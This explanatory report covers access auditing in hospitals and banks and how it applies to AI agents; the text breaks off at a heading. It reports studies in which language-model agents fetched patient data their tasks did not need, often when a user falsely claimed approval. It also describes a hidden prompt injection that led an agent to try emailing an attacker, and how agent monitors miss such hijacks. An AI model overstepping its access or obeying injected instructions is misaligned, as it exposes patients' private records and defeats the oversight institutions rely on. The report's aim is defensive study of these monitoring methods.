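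During the trial, 4 of the 219 employees who were warned (2%) accessed data improperly again, compared with 90 of the 225 who were not warned (40%). The unwarned group committed 326 further violations, more than a quarter of them within ten days of the first.

The difference is too large to be explained by chance in a small sample, but the paper has weaknesses. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but says that the warned employees were "randomly selected". Its description of the statistics mentions the Medicaid costs of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which evidently belong to another study. The trial compared the email with doing nothing, so it does not show whether an email works better than a call from a manager. Warned employees also knew that the hospital was watching their logins, and the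 log would not show whether any of them had asked a colleague to look instead.

In the trial, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. In explanation-based auditing, a template that accepts repeat accesses would have explained nearly all of them. An auditor who uses that template should apply it only when the first access itself has an explanation.

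### What gives an agent a reason

An AI agent has no appointments with patients, so its reason for opening a chart must come from the task someone gave it. In Fabbri and LeFevre's terms, the path would run from the patient to a task that concerns the patient, and from that task to the agent. If an agent opened a chart to resolve a disputed invoice, for example, the hospital could explain the access if it had recorded which invoice the agent was working on. If the agent used a doctor's account, the doctor's appointment with a patient would explain everything the agent opened in that patient's chart, whether or not the task required it.

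A legitimate connection between a patient and an agent does not establish how much of the patient's chart the agent needed. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,182 tasks with invented records. Each task could be completed with limited access, and nobody was trying to trick the models. All ten sometimes fetched sensitive data the task didn't require, for instance by requesting every field of a patient's record when two laboratory values would have been enough. The rate ranged from 7% of cases for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks tended to fetch more unneeded data, so an institution cannot assume that a more capable agent will fetch less of it.

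Some newer models did much better on medical tasks. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) reports 374,000 trials with five models and invented patients. Some tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, required no names or other identifiers, but the agent had a tool that would return them. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool, and GPT-5.5 used it in about 0.5% of trials without a written privacy policy and in none with one. The other three models used it in 10% to 24% of trials, excluding those with an instruction to gather everything. Pressure in the request accounted for most of this use. These three models used the tool in about 1% of trials or fewer when the request was plain, but in 43% to 76% when the user falsely stated that the workflow had approval.

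Under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unneeded lookups left no identifier in the final answer, so a supervisor who read only the answers would have missed them. Lee and colleagues recommend that access logs record every tool call an agent makes, along with the task and purpose of the call.

They also tested checks that allow or block a call before it runs. One simple rule allowed the identifier tool only for certain types of task. It blocked every unneeded call and no needed ones, but this was guaranteed because the rule used the same labels as the scoring. In a hospital, someone would have to write those labels for every kind of work the agent does. When Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the checker and was given the same criterion in words, it also blocked every unneeded call, but it wrongly blocked 0.6% of the needed ones.

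### Baselines built on people

Anomaly detection is less reliable for agents because they work so quickly. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes monitoring software for health records that learns users' normal activity and alerts when many requests arrive in a short time. An authorized agent that reads 60 notes to write a summary could look exactly like an attacker. If the hospital raises the threshold to stop these alerts, a thief who takes over the agent's account can copy records at the same speed without triggering an alert.

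Even a separate baseline for each agent has limits, because an agent's work varies with its tasks. The choice of what to record also matters. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that considered only the types of operation an agent performed, and it flagged about 41% of harmless sessions. An agent that recalls a project deadline and emails it to the team performs the same operations as one that sends stored secrets to an outsider, and only the recipient's address differs. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), another detector, trained on 35,000 artificial records of agent activity, flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

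Checking against the task worked better in a comparison in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026). Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the permitted tools, limits on what the agent may pass to them, and sometimes their order. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan. In one example, the user asked who was coming to a networking event, so the plan contained only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contained a hidden instruction to email an attacker. The agent tried to send the email, but the check blocked it because the plan did not include sending email.

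At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this check caught 76% of hijacks, while detectors based on past behaviour caught 7% to 12%. The table compares these figures with results from other recent tests. The last column applies the formula above, again assuming that one case in 10,000 is improper.

| Test | What the detector used | Caught | False alarms | Flags per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Plan drawn from the task | 76% | 5% | About 660 |
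| Shavit | Past behaviour | 7–12% | 5% | About 4,200–7,100 |
| *TraceAegis* | Usual order and logic of tool calls | 96% | About 3% | About 350 |
| *Kernel-Level Evidence* | Operating-system records with other evidence | 86% | 1% | About 120 |

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on a clinic agent that directs patients to departments. The detector learns which tool calls normally follow one another and which symptoms lead to which department, so it can flag an agent that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Its precision was 97%, but the published figures imply that half of the test cases were anomalies and that it raised about 10 false alarms per 300 harmless cases. Where anomalies are rare, most of its flags would be wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) covers sessions in which someone had tampered with the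 agent's tools. These tests counted different things and mostly involved attacks, not curiosity about a patient, so the last column is only a rough guide, but it suggests that agent monitors face the same difficulty as hospital reviewers.

Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, also found that the full check flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. The share fell to 27.6% with a looser version that ignored the order of calls and let the agent look up the user's own data freely. The rationale for free lookups was that they do no harm until the agent changes or sends something. Hospitals could not safely copy that exemption for patient charts, because improperly reading a chart is itself harmful. The security results come from replayed logs of a 2024 model, and in a small live trial with a current agent, the attacks failed even without the check.

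Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that monitors more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, mainly from coding tools on employees' computers. It collects the user's request, the agent's stated reasoning and its tool calls. A quick check by a language model passes suspicious sessions to a slower check, which can consult company policy and the tools' source code. On the team's own benchmark, the system caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day at Uber's volume. In daily use, a related layer blocks leaks of passwords and other credentials, and 97.2% of the leaks it flagged were real. That figure covers only one kind of problem and doesn't account for leaks the layer missed.

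A warning email has no obvious equivalent for an agent, which has no job to lose and may not carry the warning into its next session. The institution can put a warning in the agent's standing instructions, and in trials by Lee and colleagues, stricter written policies reduced unneeded lookups, but the three weaker models still made them in 1% to 7% of trials under the strictest policy. Removing the tool or narrowing the account's permissions is more reliable and can take effect for every copy of the agent at once. If a person prompted the access, for example by falsely claiming it was approved, the hospital can still email that person a warning the same night.

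## How powerful accounts are locked up, lent out and recorded

Hospitals' methods for finding snoopers depend on a log that is complete and unaltered. Someone with an administrator's account can get around the log or change it. Suppose a bank's database administrator wants to know how much money a neighbour has. A branch employee would look the neighbour up in the customer application, which logs the search. The administrator can query the database directly, which leaves no entry in the application's log. The database may keep its own log, but the administrator may be able to switch it off or edit it.

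Shared logins make it harder to tell who made a change. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) describes an administrator who uses a shared login to add an account to a company directory. If the change turns out to be a mistake, an investigator has to search the logs and then interview everyone who knew the password.

Waltermire and colleagues' guide shows how privileged access management can prevent this. The team built three example systems from commercial products in a NIST laboratory, with help from the vendors. The laboratory was much simpler than a real bank, and the guide remains a draft because NIST stopped developing it in July 2022. It still explains the mechanics in more detail than the binding rules do.

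### From the inventory to the new password

An institution first has to find its powerful accounts. Discovery software searches for accounts with administrator rights, including those that inherit the rights from a group. Waltermire and colleagues warn that the search will miss an account an intruder creates on one server, outside the central directory, unless it covers such local accounts.

The inventory also needs to cover accounts outside the IT department. The guide includes accounts for payments, payroll and social media, because their users can do serious damage without changing any system settings. In one scenario, a marketing manager plans to post a negative report from the company's Twitter account, using the shared password to avoid being identified.

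The passwords for these accounts go into a vault, a protected store that releases them under set rules. Suppose an administrator needs to repair a payments database at ten in the evening. The steps below follow the laboratory systems, with two common additions, a stated reason and a human approver:

1. The administrator logs in to the access management system with a personal user name, a password and a one-time code from a phone.
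2. The administrator chooses the database server and gives a reason, such as the number of a repair ticket.
3. The system checks whether policy lets this person use this server. For the most sensitive servers, a colleague must also approve.
4. The system opens a session with administrator rights and starts recording it.
5. The session ends when the administrator closes it or the time limit expires. The guide gives four hours as an example of a limit.
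6. The system withdraws the rights or changes the password.

The system can carry out step 4 in two ways. In account sharing, it takes the password of a powerful account from the vault and logs in for the administrator. In one of the laboratory systems, a program called an application launcher did this, so the administrator could work on the server without handling the password. In account escalation, the administrator logs in to the server with a personal account, and the system gives that account extra rights for a limited time.

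The choice between account sharing and escalation affects what an auditor can learn. Under account sharing, the server's log may contain only the name of the shared account, so the auditor needs the access management system's records to find out who was using it at the time. Some organizations avoid this by keeping a separate powerful account in the vault for each administrator. Under escalation, the auditor can identify the person from the server's log alone. A stolen password is also less useful to a thief, because the account has no special rights most of the time. But in the laboratory's escalation system, the administrator connected straight to the server, so the server had to log everything of interest. The launcher sat between the administrator and the server and could record the session independently.

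A recording shows a manager which commands the administrator used, which helps to undo mistakes and investigate misuse. Few managers have time to watch every session, so Waltermire and colleagues suggest alerts for particular events or combinations of events. An auditor can also compare the recording with the reason given in step 2. If the ticket was for a slow database but the recording shows a search for one customer's balance, the administrator needs to explain the search.

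The launcher system changed the password after every session, which made any copy useless. The team chose not to do this in the system that protected its log-monitoring software, where the access management product stored the password and made the connection itself.

### Who controls the access management system

All this gives the people who run the access management system great power. According to Waltermire and colleagues, an intruder who took over its policy settings could change what anyone in the organization was authorized to do. They recommend two-person control of the vault and more than one approval for any policy change. They also recommend that each part of the system have only one or two administrators, who are responsible for that part alone.

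The records need protection too. The laboratory systems encrypted log entries on their way to the monitoring software, which then stored them as plain text. An intruder who reached the stored entries could have altered or deleted them, unless the institution had added tamper-evident storage.

Administrators also need a way in when the system itself fails. The guide suggests that managers may write down the emergency passwords and keep them in a physical vault with limited access. This break-the-glass access may bypass the session recorder, so an auditor should compare the physical vault's sign-out sheet with the servers' own logs and check that someone changed the passwords afterwards.

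New York requires financial companies to follow some of these practices. *Access privileges and management*, section 500.7 of the state's cybersecurity rule, requires companies to limit the number of privileged accounts, what each can do, and when staff may use them. Companies must also review all access at least once a year and promptly remove a person's access when they leave. Memorial, the Florida hospital system where an intruder used a former employee's login for a year, would have broken that last requirement if it had been a New York bank.

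Larger firms, which the rule calls Class A companies, must also monitor privileged activity and implement "a privileged access management solution". That duty took effect on May 1, 2025, according to *PAM at the center of 23 NYCRR Part 500 compliance*, a guide from Delinea, which sells such products. Section 500.7 does not list the features a solution must have, and it doesn't mention session recording, stated reasons for access or password changes after use. Two banks could therefore both report having a solution but hold very different evidence about what their administrators did.

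### Accounts with no person behind them

Waltermire and colleagues count service accounts as privileged and note that the users of an access management system may be programs. But their step-by-step examples begin with a person who types a password and reads a code from a phone. A program that starts at two in the morning has nobody there to do this, so it needs a password or key that it can find without help. Programmers often put one in a script or a settings file, and anyone who can read the file can use the account.

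Once the password is moved to a vault, the program still has to prove its identity to the vault. If it uses another password, that password also has to be stored somewhere. One alternative is to identify the program by where and how it is running. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software its own cryptographic identity, among the standards NIST may test for agents. SPIRE, related software, checks a program before issuing the identity, so programmers don't need to put a permanent password in the script.

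Old service accounts are also hard to change. Suppose six programs at a bank share one account. An administrator who changes the password has to update all six at once, and any program left out will fail the next time it runs. Staff therefore have a good reason not to change the password, sometimes for years. The account also needs enough permissions for all six programs. If each needs ten different tables, the account can reach 60, so each program can reach 50 tables it doesn't need.

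The log records the account but not which of the six programs made a request. An auditor may be able to identify the program from the machine and time of the request, if the programs run on different machines or at different hours. The auditor cannot ask a program why it opened a record, and the programmer who wrote it may have left. The annual review in the New York rule therefore works for a service account only if the bank has named a person who must justify the account's permissions.

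A service account that always connects from one server at two in the morning is easier to monitor than an administrator who may work from anywhere at any time. The bank can refuse connections to the account from other machines, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

### The key that opened Treasury workstations

In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen digital key to get into US Treasury computers. BeyondTrust, a company that sells access management products, used the key to secure a cloud service that let technicians work on Treasury employees' computers remotely. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee, the U.S. Treasury Department (2024) reported that the intruder used the key to override the service's security, reach certain workstations in the Treasury's Departmental Offices and open unclassified documents on them.

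The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) summarizes what BeyondTrust later published about the theft. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to enter one of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud accounts and obtained an API key there. An API key is a secret that one program presents to another to prove its authority. This key also worked on a separate Amazon account, which ran the remote support service. The intruder used the key to reset local passwords in the service, and the breach affected 17 customers.

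BeyondTrust had separated the two Amazon accounts, but the key linked them. A list of each account's users would have revealed this only if it also recorded where each key was stored and everything the key could open. Password vaulting at the Treasury would have helped little, because the key belonged to the supplier. A bank that vaults its own passwords can have the same weakness if a supplier holds a key to its systems.

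The key also remained usable for about three days after the first sign of trouble. BeyondTrust noticed possibly abnormal behaviour on December 2, confirmed it on December 5 and then revoked the key, according to CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*. The Treasury says BeyondTrust warned it on December 8. If each key had expired after 15 minutes, the intruder would have needed about 288 new ones to keep access for those three days. That would have stopped someone who had only copied the key, but might not have stopped someone who could still reach the system that issued new keys.

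The Treasury said in its letter that detailed logs had helped its response. The logs were useful because the supplier's warning had told investigators what to look for. Without that warning, they might have revealed much less, since the service was meant to provide remote access to workstations. The Treasury attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state-sponsored group and later sanctioned a Chinese hacker, Yin Kecheng, over it.

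### Horizon and the accounts that could change the books

At the British Post Office, the powerful accounts belonged to legitimate staff at Fujitsu, the supplier that built and supported the Horizon system. Thousands of Post Office branches have used Horizon for their bookkeeping since 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of them. It was therefore crucial to know whether anyone else could have changed a branch's financial records.

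Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said that support staff could change Post Office branch transactions without the subpostmaster knowing. *Witness statement of Stephen Paul Parker*, written for Fujitsu's side of the case, rejected Roll's claim that staff frequently added, edited or deleted transactions without telling the branches. The Post Office's technical expert then told the court he had "established" that Roll could not have made such changes without the subpostmaster knowing. Before the trial began, Fujitsu's witnesses accepted in further statements that it had been possible to insert transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In December 2019, the High Court found that the expert had been obviously wrong and had failed to be impartial.

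That dispute concerned the first version of Horizon, which the Post Office replaced in 2010. The evidence about the next version, Horizon Online, included a Fujitsu fault ticket. The judge, Fraser (2019), describes the ticket in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* and explains that Fujitsu's original design closely resembled privileged access management. Support staff would normally have a read-only role in the branch database. If an emergency required a change to the data, the security team could temporarily give them a second role, called APPSUP, described in the ticket as "extremely powerful". For routine corrections, Fujitsu had also built tools that wrote to the audit log.

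In practice, all the support staff had the APPSUP role permanently until 2012. The cause seems to have been the script that created their accounts, since Fujitsu proposed changing it as the fix. The experts for both sides agreed that anyone with the role could do whatever they wanted in the system. According to one entry in the ticket, any unaudited change to the branch database would be a security breach, and session logs must accompany every emergency use of APPSUP. Another entry, referring to the Post Office, reads, "The customer is not aware of this problem or change". The entries run from February 2011 to June 2015.

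The three questions that an access audit asks have very different answers here:

| Question | Answer for Fujitsu's support staff |
|---|---|
| Intended permission | Read the branch database, and change it only in an approved emergency |
| Effective permission until 2012 | Change anything at any time |
| Exercised access | Disputed at trial |

The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, gave the court a figure for how often staff had used the role. Parker challenged the figure based only on an impression. Fraser accepted Coyne's evidence and found that Fujitsu could have produced much better evidence.

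A log from an approved tool is a complete record of changes only if nobody can make those changes another way, so the audited tools could not settle the question either. *Alan Bates and others v Post Office Limited Coyne 2 Report*, an annotated extract from the later public inquiry's papers, includes Coyne's argument that even if staff had used the official correction tool only once, privileged users could have made similar corrections without it.

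None of this proves that Fujitsu staff caused a particular shortfall. Software faults could cause shortfalls on their own, and Fraser found 25 faults in Horizon that could affect branch accounts. In a 2017 case, a customer's £100 top-up timed out, the clerk repeated it, and Horizon debited the branch £200. Fujitsu's note on the fault gave user error as a possible explanation, but the judge went through the log line by line and found no basis for it. A shortfall could come from a mistake at the counter, a software fault or a change by Fujitsu, and a subpostmaster needed reliable records of the use of privileged accounts to rule out the last.

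The public inquiry has gone further on what employees knew. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, writes in its *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) that he is satisfied that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew Horizon Online sometimes showed gains and losses that were not real. That volume deals mainly with people's suffering and their compensation, and Williams left the supporting evidence for a later one.

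### Three ways to give an agent access

An AI agent needs credentials too, but a hidden instruction in an email or web page can mislead it. An attacker may be able to trick the language model into revealing anything it can see, which affects how an institution should provide the credentials.

The simplest method is to let the agent take a password from a vault, as an administrator would. The password then becomes part of the text that the model processes. The agent might include it in a report, pass it to another agent or save it in its notes for the next session. Copies may remain in the institution's records of the agent's work. Changing the password after each task limits the damage but does not prevent misuse during the task.

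Another method is to issue a credential for each task that expires after a short time and covers only the data the task requires. For the disputed invoice at the hospital, the agent could receive a token to read one invoice and the related part of one chart for ten minutes. As with account escalation, the agent has no lasting rights. Someone must still decide what each kind of task requires, and the issuer must keep a record of what every token allowed.

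The institution can also put a broker between the agent and the other systems. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential, and the broker adds the credential and passes the request on. The agent never receives the credential, just as the administrator never had to handle the password in the application launcher system. The broker can also log every tool call at a point that the agent doesn't control.

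| Method | What a tricked agent could reveal | What it could still do | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password from a vault | A password that works until someone changes it | Anything the account can do | Checkout record and the target system's log |
| Token for one task | A token that soon expires, if the model can see it | Anything the token allows | The issuer's record of each token |
| Broker | No credential | Anything the broker will pass on | The broker's log of every call |

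The broker protects the secret but does not by itself stop a harmful request. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to request a payment to an attacker, a broker that checks only the agent's identity will send a valid payment instruction. Surapani and colleagues call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the requester may not have for that operation. They point out that the person who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action and the software that holds the credentials may all be separate. The broker therefore has to check each request against the task. The broker would also hold credentials for many systems, making it as attractive a target as BeyondTrust's key.

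The methods work well together. A broker can obtain a short-lived token for each task and hide it from the model. The agent then can't reveal the token, and an intruder who copies it can use it only briefly.

Some parts of privileged access management need adjusting for agents. A four-hour limit restricts an administrator who types commands by hand, but an agent that makes one call per second could make 14,400 calls in that time, so an institution would also need to limit the number of records or the amount of money involved. Human approval is also hard to scale. At Uber's volume of 10,000 agent sessions a day, approvals that took a minute each would occupy about 21 people for eight hours a day, and they would probably approve most requests without much thought. It makes more sense to save human approval for unusual tasks and let software approve routine ones within limits people have set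 in advance.

### An agent with its own login

Some banks give AI agents their own accounts. BNY, a large American bank, has AI agents with their own logins, which it calls digital employees. As with a hospital's AI feature, a separate login distinguishes the agent's actions from those of staff but does not show who assigned the task. It also lets the bank suspend the agent without locking out a person.

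It is still unsettled how long an agent's identity should last. Booth and colleagues ask whether it should be fixed or exist only for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware or software, and how institutions should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Their paper is a request for comments that closed in April 2026 and sets no requirements for banks. It covers only agents inside an organization and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

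A bank can give an agent a lasting identity but issue it credentials that expire when each task ends. Annual reviewers can then follow the agent's history, whereas an identity that disappeared after each task would leave them little to examine. The expiring credentials avoid the problems of old service accounts, which combined permanent identities with permanent credentials.

Section 500.7 of the New York rule does not mention AI agents, and some of its language fits them awkwardly. Companies must limit access to what is necessary for "the user's job", but an agent's job may change whenever someone connects a new tool. They must also end access promptly after departures, but it is unclear what counts as a departure for an agent. A bank could treat the end of a project as one and have the agent's owner close the account. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and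 removing identities across many systems, which could help the bank find everywhere the agent still has access.

If a supplier replaces an agent's language model, the agent may also behave differently while its name and permissions in the bank's systems stay the same. The bank could treat this like a new employee taking over an old job, by reviewing the account's permissions and recording the date of the change and the model version.

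## How banks stop one person, or one program, from completing a transaction alone

Banks divide each payment among several employees to stop a payments clerk from sending the bank's money to a friend, which restricting administrators' accounts does not prevent. In the basic arrangement, called maker-checker, one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) approves or rejects it. Large payments usually involve more employees.

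Suppose a bank owes a software supplier $2 million. An operations clerk enters the supplier's account number, the amount and the invoice number. A supervisor compares the entry with the invoice and the contract and approves it. A treasury employee checks that the bank has the funds and has not already paid the invoice, then releases the payment to the payment network. The next morning, an accountant who took no part in the payment reconciles it by comparing the bank's books with a statement from the other bank that handled the money.

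| Step | Who does it | What could happen without the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Operations clerk | A clerk who can also add suppliers could invent one and bill the bank |
| Approval | Supervisor | The clerk could approve a false or mistyped entry |
| Release | Treasury employee | The supervisor could send a duplicate payment or one above the bank's limits |
| Reconciliation | Accountant | Whoever sent a wrong payment could also hide the gap it left in the books |

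An approval protects the bank only if it applies to the payment the bank sends. A supervisor who corrects the account number becomes the payment's maker, so somebody else needs to check it. Payment software can enforce this by cancelling the approval whenever anyone edits the entry. A record of the approval is useful to an auditor if it ties the approval to an exact payee and amount.

### Keeping the books true to the world

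The best-known theory of this practice comes from Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on how commercial security differs from military security. It relies on two mechanisms, well-formed transactions and separation of duty. Well-formed transactions let users change data only through programs that keep the records consistent with one another, for example by matching every debit with a credit. Separation of duty keeps the records consistent with events outside the computer. A computer can't normally verify that a delivery arrived, so the company assigns parts of the operation to different people and relies on their reports matching.

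Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, use an example from Clark and Wilson in which a company orders goods, records the invoice, confirms the delivery and authorizes the payment. Requiring a different person for each step may be excessive, since whoever places the order can safely record the invoice too. The company might instead require at least three people for the whole task and bar anyone from both ordering goods and authorizing payment for them.

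US law mostly sets the required result and lets companies choose the method. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires public companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their managers to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also give an opinion. Managers would struggle to call their controls effective if one clerk could enter and approve any payment, although Section 404 does not mention maker-checker. US bank regulators' information security guidelines explicitly list dual control and segregation of duties among the measures a bank must consider for staff with access to customer information.

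### Static and dynamic separation

Most large systems use role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles, such as clerk or supervisor, and gives each employee one or more roles. A bank can use it to separate duties in advance by never giving one person two conflicting roles, which is called static separation. A database manual from the software company Sybase gives the example of barring any user from being both a "payment_requestor" and a "payment_approver".

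Under dynamic separation, an employee may enter some payments and approve others, but the system keeps a history of each payment and rejects approval from the person who entered it. Small offices need this flexibility because three people cannot fill four roles that must each be held by a different person. Nash and Poland found that real businesses used dynamic policies and that these could work efficiently. They also described a widely used commercial product that applied separation of duty to financial transactions.

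Static separation can fail when people change jobs. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, loses his permission to order, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. An auditor who compared current roles with current rules would find nothing wrong. The company could prevent this by clearing Bob's open orders before he changes jobs or by keeping a history of those orders.

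The term "dynamic separation of duty" can also mislead an auditor. The American standard for role-based access control uses it for a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this rule does not separate duties. A user can log in as a requestor, enter a payment, log out, then log back in as an approver and approve it. The rule still serves least privilege, because it limits what a user can do by accident at any one moment.

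### A rule about groups of users

Li and colleagues define the static goal in terms of the *n* permissions that a sensitive task requires and a chosen number *k* between 2 and *n*. The system is safe if no group of fewer than *k* users together holds all *n* permissions. Setting *k* to 2 prevents any single user from completing the task, and setting it to 3 also prevents any pair from doing so.

Consider a small office with three roles. Clerks can enter payments, supervisors can approve them and treasury staff can release them.

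| Employee | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clerk, treasury | Enter, release |
| Ben | Supervisor | Approve |
| Carla | Clerk | Enter |

Nobody holds all three permissions, so the office is safe for *k* = 2. It is not safe for *k* = 3, because Ana and Ben can complete a payment without anyone else. The manager therefore moves the treasury role from Ana to Carla, takes away Carla's clerk role, and bans anyone from holding two roles. After these changes, every payment needs all three employees.

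A month later, an administrator adds the "enter" permission to the treasury role so that Carla can fix typing errors. Everyone still has only one role, so no one violates the ban, but Carla and Ben can now complete a payment on their own. The ban restricts roles, while the goal concerns permissions, so changing what a role can do can defeat the goal without breaking the ban. Li and colleagues warn against treating such bans as the goal itself. An auditor needs to see the goal in writing and test the actual permissions against it.

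A rule that no one may hold all three permissions would still let Ana have both "enter" and "approve", but not "release". She could then approve her own false entry, and a treasury employee who checked only the bank's funds would release it. The office therefore needs another rule, with *k* = 2, that covers only entry and approval.

Testing the goal directly can take an enormous number of checks. In a bank with 5,000 users, an auditor would test 5,000 individuals for *k* = 2, about 12.5 million pairs for *k* = 3, and about 26 trillion groups of four for *k* = 5. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. Once someone names a group that holds all the permissions, an auditor can quickly verify that the system is unsafe, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no such group exists.

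The proof uses set covering, the problem of deciding whether *B* sets from a given list together contain every item in a larger set. Each item becomes a permission, each listed set becomes a user, and *k* is set to *B* + 1. The system is then unsafe exactly when *B* of the sets cover every item. A fast general test for separation of duty would therefore also solve set covering, which computer scientists have long known to be hard.

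This matters less for banks because the effort grows exponentially only with *k*, which is 2 or 3 in most maker-checker rules. Checking that nobody breaks a ban on combining roles is easy, but checking that a set of such bans guarantees the goal is also coNP-complete, even when *k* is 2. Li and colleagues suggest using programs called SAT solvers, which often handle such problems well in practice. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for a related safety problem in next-generation access control, a newer model. Their algorithm was much faster than trying every possibility, but it came close to its worst case on realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

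### Société Générale: many checks, one source

Dividing permissions among departments did not stop Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, from hiding enormous unauthorized bets on share prices, even though the departments mostly followed their procedures. The bets had cost the bank €4.9 billion by January 2008. His main method was to enter fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the risk of the real ones, then remove them before anyone asked the other party for confirmation. In *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's inspectors counted 947 such trades.

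Some of the failures were lapses in the separation of duties. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter certain accounting adjustments, but the computer systems did not block traders from entering them, and Kerviel used these adjustments to hide his profits. After his manager resigned in January 2007, the bank left the post empty for two and a half months. That March, Kerviel himself validated the earnings of his main portfolio. An assistant in a separate department entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion but could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts.

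The inspectors also found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. One trade had a maturity date on a Saturday, when markets are closed, and others lacked a broker's name. Staff generally followed their procedures, which required them to ask about the discrepancy and get it corrected. They did not verify Kerviel's answers, some of which he supported with forged emails.

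For example, on January 7, 2008, a risk report showed an exposure to one trading partner so large that staff suspected a data error. An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted not understanding his reply. On January 9, Kerviel cancelled the eight trades behind the figure. The alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

Accounting staff found the same eight trades on January 15, because their calculation of the bank's required capital used data from a week earlier. Another department told them it had received confirmations, but these were forged. Kerviel then named a different trading partner and forged an email from that firm too. The bank discovered the fraud when a manager suggested telephoning the firm, and the call showed that the trade was fictitious.

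A dozen or more employees had looked at those trades. Most of their checks depended on what Kerviel told them, so each checker added little independent evidence. But the telephone call reached someone he did not control. The report is the bank's account of its own failure, and Kerviel disputed part of it. He told prosecutors that the bank's "complacency" made him think it knew what he was doing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank ignored warning signs*.

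### Bangladesh Bank: an intruder in the employees' place

In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, after trying to take nearly $1 billion. *Criminal Complaint*, a 2018 sworn statement by an FBI agent named Shields, describes how the US government believes they did it. The statement supports charges against a North Korean programmer, so its claims are allegations, not a court's findings.

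The hackers emailed Bangladesh Bank employees in early 2015, posing as a job applicant with a link to a résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. Over the next year the hackers moved through the bank's network, and on January 29, 2016, they reached its system for SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. There they could impersonate employees authorized to create and send messages. They instructed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to move money from Bangladesh Bank's account to accounts in the Philippines and Sri Lanka. The messages passed authentication because they came from the bank's real system. A bank in Sri Lanka stopped a $20 million transfer, but $81 million reached the Philippines.

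Separation of duty works only if a different person controls each account. An intruder who can use both the maker's and the checker's accounts can satisfy a maker-checker rule alone, and the log will attribute the payment to two employees. A bank can make this harder by having each employee confirm payments on a separate device, so that controlling one computer is not enough to complete a payment.

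The hackers also interfered with reconciliation. Bangladesh Bank's system normally printed a confirmation of each message and kept a copy in a database. According to Shields, the malware disrupted both records. On the morning of Friday, February 5, during the Bangladeshi weekend, an official found the printer tray empty and could not print the messages manually. He thought it was an ordinary fault, according to his complaint to the police (Insurance Journal, 2016). The hackers controlled the system that produced the bank's local records. They would have found it much harder to alter a statement obtained directly from the New York Fed over a separate connection.

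### Citigroup: two people and a very large number

Two checks can fail even when no one lies or breaks in. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The payments employee and a second employee assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), which relied on Financial Times reporting. A third employee noticed the error 90 minutes after the bank processed the transaction. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

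Fortune (2025) reports that the third employee spotted a problem with the bank's account balances, where an error that two people can overlook on a payment form may be obvious. Citigroup told Fortune that the mistake had "no impact to the bank or our client" (quoted in Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). But the bank had also had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in the previous year, according to *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025).

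The amount was nearly three times the annual output of the US economy. An ordinary program with a fixed ceiling on credits could have blocked it without a person or an AI having to judge it. Banks should use such limits wherever they can define them, and save reviewers for questions that a limit cannot settle, such as whether an invoice is genuine.

### An agent as maker or checker

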